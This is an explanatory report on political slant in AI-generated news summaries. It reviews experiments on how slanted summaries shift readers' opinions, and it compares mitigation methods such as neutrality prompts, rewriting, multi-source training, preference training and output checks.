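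Giving a chatbot reliable sources is not enough to prevent errors if it still uses unreliable ones. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) examined more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information, but these still made significant errors. Across all six chatbots, errors often came from websites that had the facts wrong.

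The main objection to ratings and filters is that whoever controls them gains power over the answers. Readers can ignore a bad rating, but they never see a page that has been filtered out. If several AI companies licensed the same list, one rater's mistake or political bias would affect all of their products, and disputes like the one between Republican politicians and NewsGuard would matter more. Leaving the filtering to Google or OpenAI doesn't remove this concern, because outsiders know even less about how those companies rank pages.

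An AI search system has to choose some pages over others, so someone has the power to favour certain sources even if nobody publishes a rating. A rule about conduct would probably be easier to defend than a score for general reliability. For example, a company could exclude sites that pose as local newspapers and hide who runs them, whichever party they support. Outsiders could check each decision without agreeing on where the political centre is.

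Such a rule would still affect the parties unequally, and the party affected more would change over time. In NewsGuard's sample, about three times as many answers cited a left-leaning site as a right-leaning one, so Democrats would lose more citations. The same rule would have hurt conservatives more if it had been applied to Metric Media's nearly 1,300 sites a few years earlier. A company that adopts the rule should publish the list of sites it excludes and its reason for each, so that both parties can check whether it applied the same standard to them.

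## Does slant in a summary change what readers think?

Slanted summaries can shift readers' opinions, usually by a small amount and mainly on subjects readers know little about. Researchers have shown this in a few experiments, but the slant always came from an AI model or its instructions. None of the experiments tested whether readers react to a loaded term that a summariser copied from its source.

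### Four accounts of two little-known events

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events. These were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

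The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions: Wikipedia's accounts, GPT-4o's default accounts, or GPT-4o accounts with a liberal or a conservative slant. They told the model to write as a historian and teacher for the default version, and used survey data to give it a set of liberal or conservative opinions for the slanted ones. All the AI accounts were factually accurate.

After each account, readers answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use their curricula to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across both events.

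| Account | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | 0.28 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, which compares the difference between two groups with the spread of opinions within them:

*d = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation of the opinions*

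An effect of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default account would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia's account about 54% of the time. If the two accounts had the same effect, the figure would be 50%. For the liberal account, it is 58%.

The liberal account moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative account had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points to the right. Resistance to opposing views alone would not explain this difference, because the liberal account moved conservatives too. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write conservatively conflicted with GPT-4o's own leaning and produced less persuasive text.

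The default account had no significant effect within any of the three groups. Smaller groups make effects harder to detect, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. So the evidence that GPT-4o's default accounts influence readers is weaker than the evidence that its deliberately slanted ones do. Wikipedia is also an imperfect neutral baseline. If its accounts of these events lean conservative, GPT-4o's default accounts could be closer to the centre than Wikipedia's.

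The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Daniel Karell said accounts of the September 11 attacks or the January 6 riot would probably have had no effect, because many people already hold firm views about them. He called the effects modest and said they might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, though nobody has tested this.

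An experiment in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) also suggests that familiarity with a topic protects people from slant. Participants used an AI search tool that gave them information either for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. For most voters, Governor Lind's levy would probably be closer in familiarity to ranked-choice voting than to September 11, although many would at least know Lind's party.

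### One-sided summaries of balanced search results

Search engines usually show other results below an AI summary. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a one-sided summary still influences readers when the other side is on the same page.

The researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote these summaries under instructions to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. Participants rated the food or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial, with higher scores being more favourable.

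| Summary | Average attitude, summary at top | Average attitude, summary in middle |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 3.89 | 3.74 |
| Harms only | 2.92 | 3.17 |

People who read no summary averaged 3.43. With the two positions combined, each type of summary moved attitudes about 0.4 points in its own direction, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, so people who read opposite summaries ended up almost 0.8 points apart.

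Putting the summary at the top made it somewhat more persuasive. The difference was clear for summaries of harms (0.26 points) but could be chance for summaries of benefits (0.15 points). Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The harm summaries did change both, by about a third of a point, but the effects of the benefit summaries were small enough to be chance.

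The summaries contained only information from the results on the page, so the experiment isolates selection slant fairly well. They resemble the invented summary that left out Lind's argument about rural hospitals, except that Xu and colleagues' participants had the missing arguments in front of them, a protection that someone who sees only a browser summary lacks. About three-quarters of the people shown a summary reported noticing and reading it, so the effect on those who read one may be larger than the average effect.

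There are also reasons to expect smaller effects in ordinary use. Participants could not open any of the results, and the web addresses were all fictitious, so they could not favour sources they trusted. Real summaries are rarely as one-sided as these. The researchers measured attitudes immediately after participants read the summaries, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted.

### Summaries that reverse a product review

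The largest effect comes from a shopping experiment in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the sentiment study by Alessa and colleagues. In this version, 26.42% of summaries changed the sentiment, up from 21.86% in the earlier one, though much of that share may be judge error. The increase comes entirely from adding two newer models. One of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, changed the sentiment of 41.9% of news interviews and 26.5% of reviews.

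The researchers also measured whether summaries favoured the beginning of their sources. They divided each source into thirds and counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its similarity score was at least 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. On average, 10.12% of summaries did so. This could affect how much loaded wording carries over into summaries, because Fan and colleagues found that such wording is concentrated in the first quarter of news articles. But reporters also tend to put the most important facts first, so favouring the beginning isn't always a fault. One peer reviewer of the paper similarly objected that summarising always involves choosing what to emphasise.

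The same reviewer noted that the researchers had not tested whether any of these changes affected people's decisions. In response, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) added an experiment in which people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read about products including headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The summaries also raised the price they would pay by 4.5%.

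The increase from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, which means people were about 62% more likely to buy (84 ÷ 52 = 1.62). The paper and the university both describe this incorrectly as "32% more likely."

The more serious problem is that the researchers used only summaries in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the original tests of four models, this happened in about 4% of review summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which might make people less likely to buy. The experiment therefore shows that a badly wrong summary can change a decision, but not that AI summaries in general make people buy more.

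The result may not transfer to politics. Someone choosing a headlamp probably has no loyalty to either side and may know only what the review says, while a voter reading about a levy often has a party, opinions about taxes and other sources of news. The choice of headlamp depends mostly on whether it works, but a view of the levy also depends on how much someone values rural hospitals compared with lower taxes.

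The summaries in the shopping experiment also reversed the reviewer's verdict, so a buyer who trusted them was responding sensibly to false information. A political summary that carries over slant keeps the article's verdict, and the question is whether the article's loaded terms add anything to the facts. The shopping result is a better guide to what might happen if a model summarised an attack on the levy as support for it.

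### Does the label "AI summary" make readers more careful?

Labeling a summary as AI-generated could make readers suspicious of it, or it could reassure them that no partisan journalist wrote it. These experiments don't show which, because none compared reactions to the same slanted summary with and without the label.

The indirect evidence conflicts. Xu and colleagues found on several measures that AI summaries had more influence on people with greater general trust in AI. But *AI-Supported Information Seeking* found that people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to biased information, while those who believed in the "machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are more objective than humans, were more susceptible. Trust in AI and belief in its objectivity may therefore have different effects. Perhaps people who trust AI also use it more and know its weaknesses better, but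 this is a guess.

Many readers may not notice the label. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the label was in fairly small type, 19% of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether their page had contained an AI summary. Excluding them barely changed the results.

In experiments with product reviews, people rated a review's quality lower when they were told that AI had written it, whether or not that was true. The effect largely disappeared when researchers described the reviews as based on the experiences of verified customers, so people may mainly have suspected that the reviews were fake. Readers might not have that suspicion about a browser summary, because it appears beside a real article. Even readers who think a summary is low in quality may be influenced just as much by its slant.

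### Testing a single copied word

In every experiment so far, the slanted text differed from the comparison text in more than its loaded terms. GPT-4o's historical accounts had a different emphasis from Wikipedia's, the search summaries left out half of the argument, and the product summaries reversed the reviewer's opinion. Reader tests of rewritten headlines come closer to isolating the effect of wording, but their results may not apply to summaries.

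Researchers could measure the effect of carry-over by writing summaries of the Lind article that are identical except for one term, then randomly assigning readers to one version or the other.

| Version with the copied term | Comparison | What the pair would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| The senate passed Governor "Tax-and-Spend Tara" Lind's levy. | The senate passed Governor Tara Lind's levy. | The nickname |
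| The senate passed the job-killing levy. | The senate passed the levy, which will eliminate jobs. | Loaded wording for the same claim |
| The senate passed the job-killing levy. | The senate passed the levy, which an opposition senator called "job-killing". | The loss of attribution |

*effect of carry-over = average opinion with the copied term − average opinion with the comparison*

Both versions in the second pair assert the claim about jobs as fact, though a good summary would attribute it. If the comparison version said only that the senate had passed the levy, readers might react to the missing claim instead of the missing insult.

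The researchers should ask readers what they think of Lind and the levy, how many jobs they expect the levy to eliminate, and who they think called it "job-killing". If readers of the copied version attribute the phrase to the AI or treat it as an established fact, that would be a harm even if their support for the levy didn't change. Asking again a week later would show whether any effect lasts.

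The experiment would need many articles, half of them slanted the other way, like the one about Governor Harlan. Otherwise the result might apply only to one nickname. The researchers should also report results separately by party, because if "Tax-and-Spend Tara" makes her opponents dislike her more and her supporters defend her more strongly, the average opinion could stay the same while the two groups move apart.

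Another group should read the full article. An insulting nickname is more prominent in a 25-word summary than in a 600-word article, so a summary that copies it could influence readers more than the article does. Or the article could influence them more, because it repeats the nickname and quotes more opponents. Without this group, researchers could measure the effect of copying a term into a summary, but not whether the summary slants readers' views more than the article does.

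All of this would take a lot of participants. For a good chance (80%) of detecting an effect when comparing two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

*people needed in each group = 16 ÷ d²*

A study would need about 800 people per group to detect an effect of 0.14, the size Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's default accounts. One word probably has less influence than a whole account, and a study would need 1,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.10.

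The researchers could test the label in the same experiment by telling half of each group that AI wrote the summary. If the label makes readers more careful, the copied term should influence them less. But if the term had an effect of 0.14 without the label and 0.07 with it, detecting that difference would take about 6,500 people in each of four groups, or 26,000 in total. Showing each person summaries of several articles would reduce that number, but participants who see several odd nicknames might guess the purpose of the experiment.

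## What reduces carry-over, and at what cost?

Instructions and automatic checks can make a summary's wording less loaded, but no method reliably restores an argument that the source or the summariser left out. Most methods also have side effects, such as lost facts, new errors or uneven treatment of the two parties. Much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly tested these methods on answers to political questions, headlines, or summaries they had a model slant on purpose.

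### Asking for neutrality

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a test by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people saw less bias, thought the answers were better and were more likely to trust them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that perceived left-leaning slant fell most among Republicans.

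The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". They may also have covered more arguments. An Alibaba model had argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people saw that answer as left-leaning. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments for both positions. The models had no article to summarise, so the test shows that an instruction can reduce slant that models add themselves, but it provides little evidence about carry-over.

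Neutrality can also turn into false balance. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the decision to the reader. Google quickly fixed the answer, but a summariser told to be balanced could similarly present a court's verdict as one opinion among several. Hall also warns that neutrality can favour the status quo, and told Harrison that it is "not a panacea".

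Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how a more detailed instruction affects summaries. Five fairly small open models wrote summaries of about 100 words each from transcripts of 100 videos from the floor of the US Congress. A larger model scored the summaries for neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased).

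| Request | Average neutrality |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.24 |
| Slanted towards one side | 1.72 |
| Slanted, with four neutrality steps added | 4.16 |

(The paper's text gives 2.14 for the slanted request, but the scores of the five models average 1.72.)

The four steps were to identify the policy, list the arguments for and against it, open neutrally and commit to a neutral summary. They almost cancelled the effect of the slanted request. The plain request's score of 4.24 is more relevant to carry-over, because speeches in Congress are often partisan and the summaries still scored close to neutral. However, the judge's neutrality score measured only whether a summary endorsed partisan views, and no human reviewers checked the scores.

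Results for news summaries are less encouraging. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave models sets of full news articles about the same event, with at least one article each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They tested four fairness prompts on one mid-sized model from each of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. One prompt gave a general instruction to be fair, another told the model to act as a fair summariser, a third set out steps to follow and a fourth listed each outlet's political leaning.

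The effects depended heavily on the model. The step-by-step prompt was the most consistent, while listing the outlets' leanings made performance worse. In all three model families, the fairness prompts also led summaries to name a smaller share of the people, organisations and places in the articles. Such summaries may be calmer, but they can also leave out the person making the other side's argument. Hall describes a similar complaint about the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 US rule that required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Critics said the rule led broadcasters to avoid those issues.

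Huang and colleagues also compared sentiment towards the two most frequently mentioned names in the articles with sentiment towards them in the summary. None of the prompts changed this similarity much. The researchers count a close match as fair because the summary reflects its sources, but a close match can also mean that the summary has carried over a source's hostility. If an instruction removed the hostility of "Tax-and-Spend Tara" from a summary, the sentiment towards Governor Lind should move away from that of the article. The result suggests that asking for fairness changes the tone of a summary more easily than its treatment of particular people.

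### Milder words and new framing

A second approach is to have a model rewrite the slanted text. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this in two experiments, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. In the first, 176 US Republicans each read ten opinion headlines and subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel. These were the ten, out of 20, that conservatives in a pilot study had trusted least. For each headline, participants saw at random either the original or a version in which OpenAI's o3-mini had replaced charged words with milder ones. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act".

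In the second experiment, 176 conservatives and 172 liberals read the same ten headlines, but this time o3-mini could restructure whole sentences. It changed one headline's description of Trump's policy from "a license to discriminate" to a "recent stance" that was "viewed as permitting discrimination".

Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether they trusted each headline, whether it told the whole story and whether they would consider its perspective. They also rated its bias against their side. The researchers then had o3-mini simulate the participants, giving it each person's age, gender, race and attitudes. The table shows how much rewriting changed conservatives' ratings.

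| Rating | Word swaps, people | Word swaps, simulated | Reframing, people | Reframing, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to its perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |

None of the four effects of word swaps on people is statistically significant, but the other effects are. The reframing figures come from an analysis that pooled people with simulated readers. The pre-registered analysis of people alone gave slightly smaller figures, such as 0.37 for trust, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of the pilot ratings. Liberals trusted the reframed headlines slightly more than the originals (by 0.16 points) and did not object to them.

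Loaded words may still matter. The instructions for the word swaps required each replacement to stay emotive and keep the original's negative or positive meaning, so "license to discriminate" became "permission to discriminate", which makes the same accusation. Deleting an insulting nickname is a bigger change. When 100 other conservatives saw the two versions side by side, they did rate the milder one as less biased, but only by 3.7 points out of 100.

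The reframing prompt also told o3-mini to match "a conservative communication style" rather than a neutral one. The original subheading said the White House wanted to make it easier for businesses to discriminate in hiring. The new one said the White House "intends to simplify hiring regulations", a change that "could permit" discrimination. The original doesn't mention simplification, and the new version doesn't say who holds the view it reports. In a summary, this rewording would introduce slant in the other direction. The experiment shows that conservatives respond better to liberal headlines in a more conservative style, but it doesn't show whether a neutral version would have worked as well.

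Conservative raters who compared each original with its rewrite saw a factual claim added, removed or altered in 24.0% of judgements for word swaps and 38.1% for reframing. The effects on readers held when Feroz and Kunst adjusted for how closely each pair matched in meaning, so factual changes probably don't explain those effects. The changes still matter to anyone who wants an accurate summary. Making false text more acceptable to opponents is also risky, and the researchers recommend checking the text's accuracy first.

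Summaries can be less slanted without being less accurate. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, Edge toned down slant the most, and the source articles supported 88% of the statements in its summaries, compared with 83% for Comet and 77% for Chrome.

Another risk is that a developer who lets a model judge its own rewriting could easily ship a tool that has no effect on people. All six OpenAI models that Feroz and Kunst tested as simulated readers predicted that word swaps would work, and three predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. Newer models were no better, and GPT-5 overestimated reframing's effect the most on three of the four ratings. The models also predicted that reframing would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side. Among real readers, strength of identification made no difference, and reframing worked best on those with little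 trust in the media.

### Learning from Wikipedia's neutrality edits

Researchers can also train a rewriting model on Wikipedia's neutrality edits. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a news-writing system that includes a small model trained this way. By the paper's own measure, the model removed 84.7% of the bias in test sentences, and adding a larger language model as a fallback raised this to 91.5%. The rewrites also had an overlap score of 0.93 out of 1 with the reference versions, but many neutrality edits change only a word or two, so a model that left every sentence unchanged would probably score well too.

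Larger models are more likely to edit too much. Feroz and Kunst cite a 2024 study by Baris Schlicht and colleagues, who found that chatbots correcting biased news often introduced factual errors, altered the meaning and made stylistic changes that expert editors considered unnecessary. They also cite a more favourable 2025 study, in which Kuo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini repeatedly revise biased passages and people judged the results less biased than the originals. The two findings are compatible because a rewrite can sound neutral and still change what the article reported.

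Wikipedia's edits are also an imperfect guide for news summaries. An encyclopedia editor can delete "job-killing" because it shouldn't appear as the encyclopedia's own claim, but a summariser may need to report that an opposition senator said it. Corrections to single sentences also don't train a model to detect that a whole argument is missing.

### Combining left, centre and right

Comparing several articles about an event can, at least in principle, help a model address selection slant, because one outlet may print what another leaves out. If a second newspaper opened its report on the levy with Lind's argument about rural hospitals, a combined summary would be less likely to omit it. Filtering out partisan pages, by contrast, reduces the material available for the summary.

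In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) set up this task using AllSides, which publishes articles from left, centre and right outlets on the same event with an expert's neutral summary. They collected 3,564 of these sets and trained a model called BART to write the expert's summary from the three articles. They noticed that headlines are a good guide to an article's slant. In coverage of a fatal shooting in Portland, one outlet's headline called the accused man a "suspect" and another called him a "gunman". Their main system therefore read the headlines as well as the articles, and wrote a neutral headline first to guide the summary.

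To measure loaded wording, they used a dictionary that rates how pleasant and how stirring each word is. Their program ignored any word that also appeared in the expert's summary, so "riot" didn't count against a model if the expert had used it. It then kept only the clearly pleasant or unpleasant words:

*arousal score = sum of the "stirring" ratings of the remaining words*

When people judged which summary in each of 50 pairs was more biased, the score agreed with them 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues measured content separately, by counting the words and phrases a summary shared with the expert's summary. They also tested faithfulness by checking whether questions had the same answers in the summary as in the articles.

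| Text | Arousal (lower is better) | Overlap with expert | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source articles | 10.40 | 8.3 | – |
| Ordinary single-article summariser | 3.32 | 10.5 | 58% |
| Ordinary multi-article summariser | 8.61 | 4.2 | 21% |
| Trained on AllSides, articles only | 2.85 | 11.7 | 59% |
| Trained on AllSides, with headlines | 2.53 | 12.1 | 46% |

The score is a sum, so much of the drop from 10.40 may come from shorter text. Training on neutral summaries helped further, but adding the headlines lowered faithfulness. In one example, three outlets covered a new investigation of President Trump by Democrats on a House committee. The version without headlines copied a right-leaning outlet's line that the earlier Russia investigation was "a waste of time and taxpayer money". The version with headlines left out that line but named the wrong committee.

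The ordinary multi-article summariser's high score seems to come partly from invented text. In another example, Trump had attacked a "phony" news story, and a model of this type added the words "dishonest" and "fake news" and a made-up quotation. The model introduced this slant even though it had been given articles to summarise.

Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, changed the training itself. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. They added a second part to it:

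*total loss = summary loss + λ × polarity loss*

*polarity loss = −log(probability of one side's article, given the other side's article)*

The summary loss is small when the model gives the expert's summary a high probability. For the polarity loss, the model reads the left-leaning article and predicts the right-leaning one word by word, then does the reverse. The researchers average the result over many pairs, without directly comparing two summaries. λ sets how much the polarity loss counts. The idea is that what the articles share is easier to predict than what only one of them contains, so training should push the model towards what they share. For example, a model could predict the 31 to 29 vote from either article about Lind, but "rammed" would be harder to predict.

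The best version, trained in both directions, lowered the arousal score from 2.53 to 1.78. People judged its summaries less biased than the older model's in 53% of comparisons, equally biased in 23% and more biased in the rest. Training in only one direction lowered the score less, to 2.33 or 2.47 depending on the direction. For most versions, the score rose again when the polarity loss was weighted more heavily than the summary loss. Choosing article pairs that differed in their information worked about as well as choosing pairs that differed in emotional wording, and it kept slightly more of the expert's content.

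A model that scores low can still make the selection of facts more one-sided while making the wording more neutral, as one of Bang and colleagues' own examples shows. In June 2020, officers used tear gas on protesters before Trump visited a church near the White House. The left-leaning and centrist headlines both mentioned the tear gas, and the expert's headline mentioned the dispersal of protesters. The best model wrote "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests". Bang and colleagues praise it for writing "protests" where the right-leaning outlet had written "riots". But the model also left out the tear gas, which was the left-leaning outlet's main point.

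Later work tries to close this gap. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the model a graph of how the events in the articles relate, and scores slanted content separately from slanted words. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) adds two other terms to the loss, including an "equal-distance" term. If, as the name suggests, this term keeps the summary equally far from the left and right articles, it could produce false balance when one side has the facts wrong.

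Combining articles has limits that better training won't remove. A fact that appears in only one article may be a partisan aside or a scoop, and a model that keeps mainly what the articles share will tend to lose both. If all three outlets omit an argument, the summary will too. Models may also represent the sides unevenly, even when given articles from each. The models that Huang and colleagues tested gave too little weight to centrist views and too much to partisan ones, the opposite of the drift towards the centre that Kennedy and colleagues reported. The two teams used different models and classifiers, so the disagreement may come from how they measured it.

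### Training on preferences and steering activations

Newer models can learn neutrality from comparisons. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, such as a neutral and a slanted summary, and marks which is better. Training then minimises this loss:

*loss = −log σ(β × (gain for the preferred response − gain for the rejected one))*

A response's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls as the neutral summary becomes more likely relative to the slanted one. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), which applies preference training to news writing, explains that DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons. Older methods require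 people or an AI to keep rating new text during training.

Preference training takes a moderate amount of data and computing. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports training on 1,716 pairs of political articles, which took two to three days per model on four high-end processors. The benefit over a good prompt is less clear. Panchagnula and colleagues found that preference training raised neutrality under a slanted request from 1.72 to 3.98, slightly less than their four-step instruction did. It did better than the instruction on two of the five models and much worse on a third. If the preferred summaries in the training data use one side's vocabulary, the model will learn to treat that vocabulary as neutral.

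Another option is steering, which changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading and writing. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait and push the model along it. Huang and colleagues suspect that prompts failed to change sentiment towards people because it is embedded too deeply in the models for instructions to alter, which would be a reason to try steering. But *Framing Matters* (2026) reports that steering and prompts both made models more sensitive to framing in a related task, where they made decisions about differently framed versions of the same situation. The researchers' own value-alignment method made the models less sensitive. No one appears to have published a test of steering on slanted news summaries.

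### Checking the finished summary

A developer can also check the summariser's output without changing the summariser. The three steps are to flag each loaded term, find who uses it in the source, and then attribute, replace or keep it. Here is how the check would work on the copied summary of the Lind article.

| Flagged term | Who uses it in the article | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "Tax-and-Spend Tara" | The reporter and an opposition senator | Replace with "Tara" |
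| "rammed" | The reporter | Replace with "passed" |
| "job-killing" | The reporter and the senator | Attribute to the senator |

The corrected summary reads: "The senate passed Governor Tara Lind's levy, 31 to 29. An opposition senator called it 'job-killing'. Lind argues that it will keep rural hospitals open." The correction adds two words, and the summary no longer asserts a disputed claim. None of these terms needed to be kept, but other summaries might need to keep a harsh word that is accurate, or the tone of an editorial.

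The one-sided summary of the same article passes this check unchanged. It reports that opponents expect the levy to lead to job losses and that two business owners expect to lay people off. None of the wording is loaded and the article supports both claims, but the summary still omits Lind's argument.

To catch that omission, the checker could also list the article's main arguments and who makes them, then look for each one in the summary. It would find the hospitals missing. If the reporter had never mentioned them, the list would be incomplete too, and the checker would need other articles about the levy. Either way, it would need a rule for how much space each side deserves, since the article quotes three people against the levy and gives Lind one paragraph.

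Panchagnula and colleagues ran the closest test. They used a forceful prompt to make five models write slanted summaries, then had each model audit its own draft for loaded language and partisan framing and rewrite it using the audit and the original transcript. Average neutrality rose from 2.47 to 4.49. Adding the four neutrality steps at the start raised the first draft's score to 3.47 but the final version's only to 4.56, so most of the improvement came from the audit and rewrite. These drafts were blatantly slanted, however, and a single copied nickname is easier to miss. The slant also came from the prompt, so the test doesn't show how well a model would trace a loaded term to an article.

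Choosing among several drafts gives less consistent results. Huang and colleagues had the largest model in each family pick the fairest summary its family had written. This made the Llama summaries more balanced between left, centre and right, barely changed the Qwen ones and made the Gemma ones worse on most measures.

Any check can correct one side more than the other. If it flags "job-killing" in the Lind article but misses "school-gutting" in the one about Governor Harlan, Lind gets a more neutral summary than Harlan. Existing products already show uneven results. The gap that Xia and colleagues found between praise and criticism of Republicans appeared in all 19 topics they examined.

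An explicit check at least leaves a record of every flag and edit. A developer could run it on hundreds of matched articles, half slanted toward each party, and count how often it attributes, replaces or keeps equivalent terms. People from both parties should review a sample of the edited text, because models are poor at predicting what readers will find neutral. Their review would be most useful for terms the check leaves unchanged, since a list of corrections omits them.

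### The methods compared

The ratings of evidence below refer to carry-over in news summaries. A method can have stronger support on another task.

| Method | Slant it can reach | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality instruction | Slant the model adds, and some wording slant | Fewer names in the summary, false balance | Mixed: good for answers to questions, but dependent on the model for summaries |
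| Swapping single words | Wording slant | Some changed facts | Weak: no detectable effect on readers of ten headlines |
| Reframing | Wording and emphasis | More changed facts, possible slant the other way | Weak: modest effects on readers of the same ten headlines |
| Combining sources | Wording slant, and selection slant if the sources differ | Loss of facts that only one outlet reports | Moderate for wording in older models, weak for selection |
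| Preference training | Whatever the training pairs target | Training time, bias in the pairs | Weak: one small test with slanted requests |
| Steering activations | Unknown | Possibly greater sensitivity to framing | None |
| Flagging and tracing terms | Wording slant and lost attribution | Over-editing, uneven flagging | Indirect: self-audits worked on deliberately slanted summaries |
| Listing missing arguments | Selection slant added by the summariser | Longer summaries, disputes over space | None |
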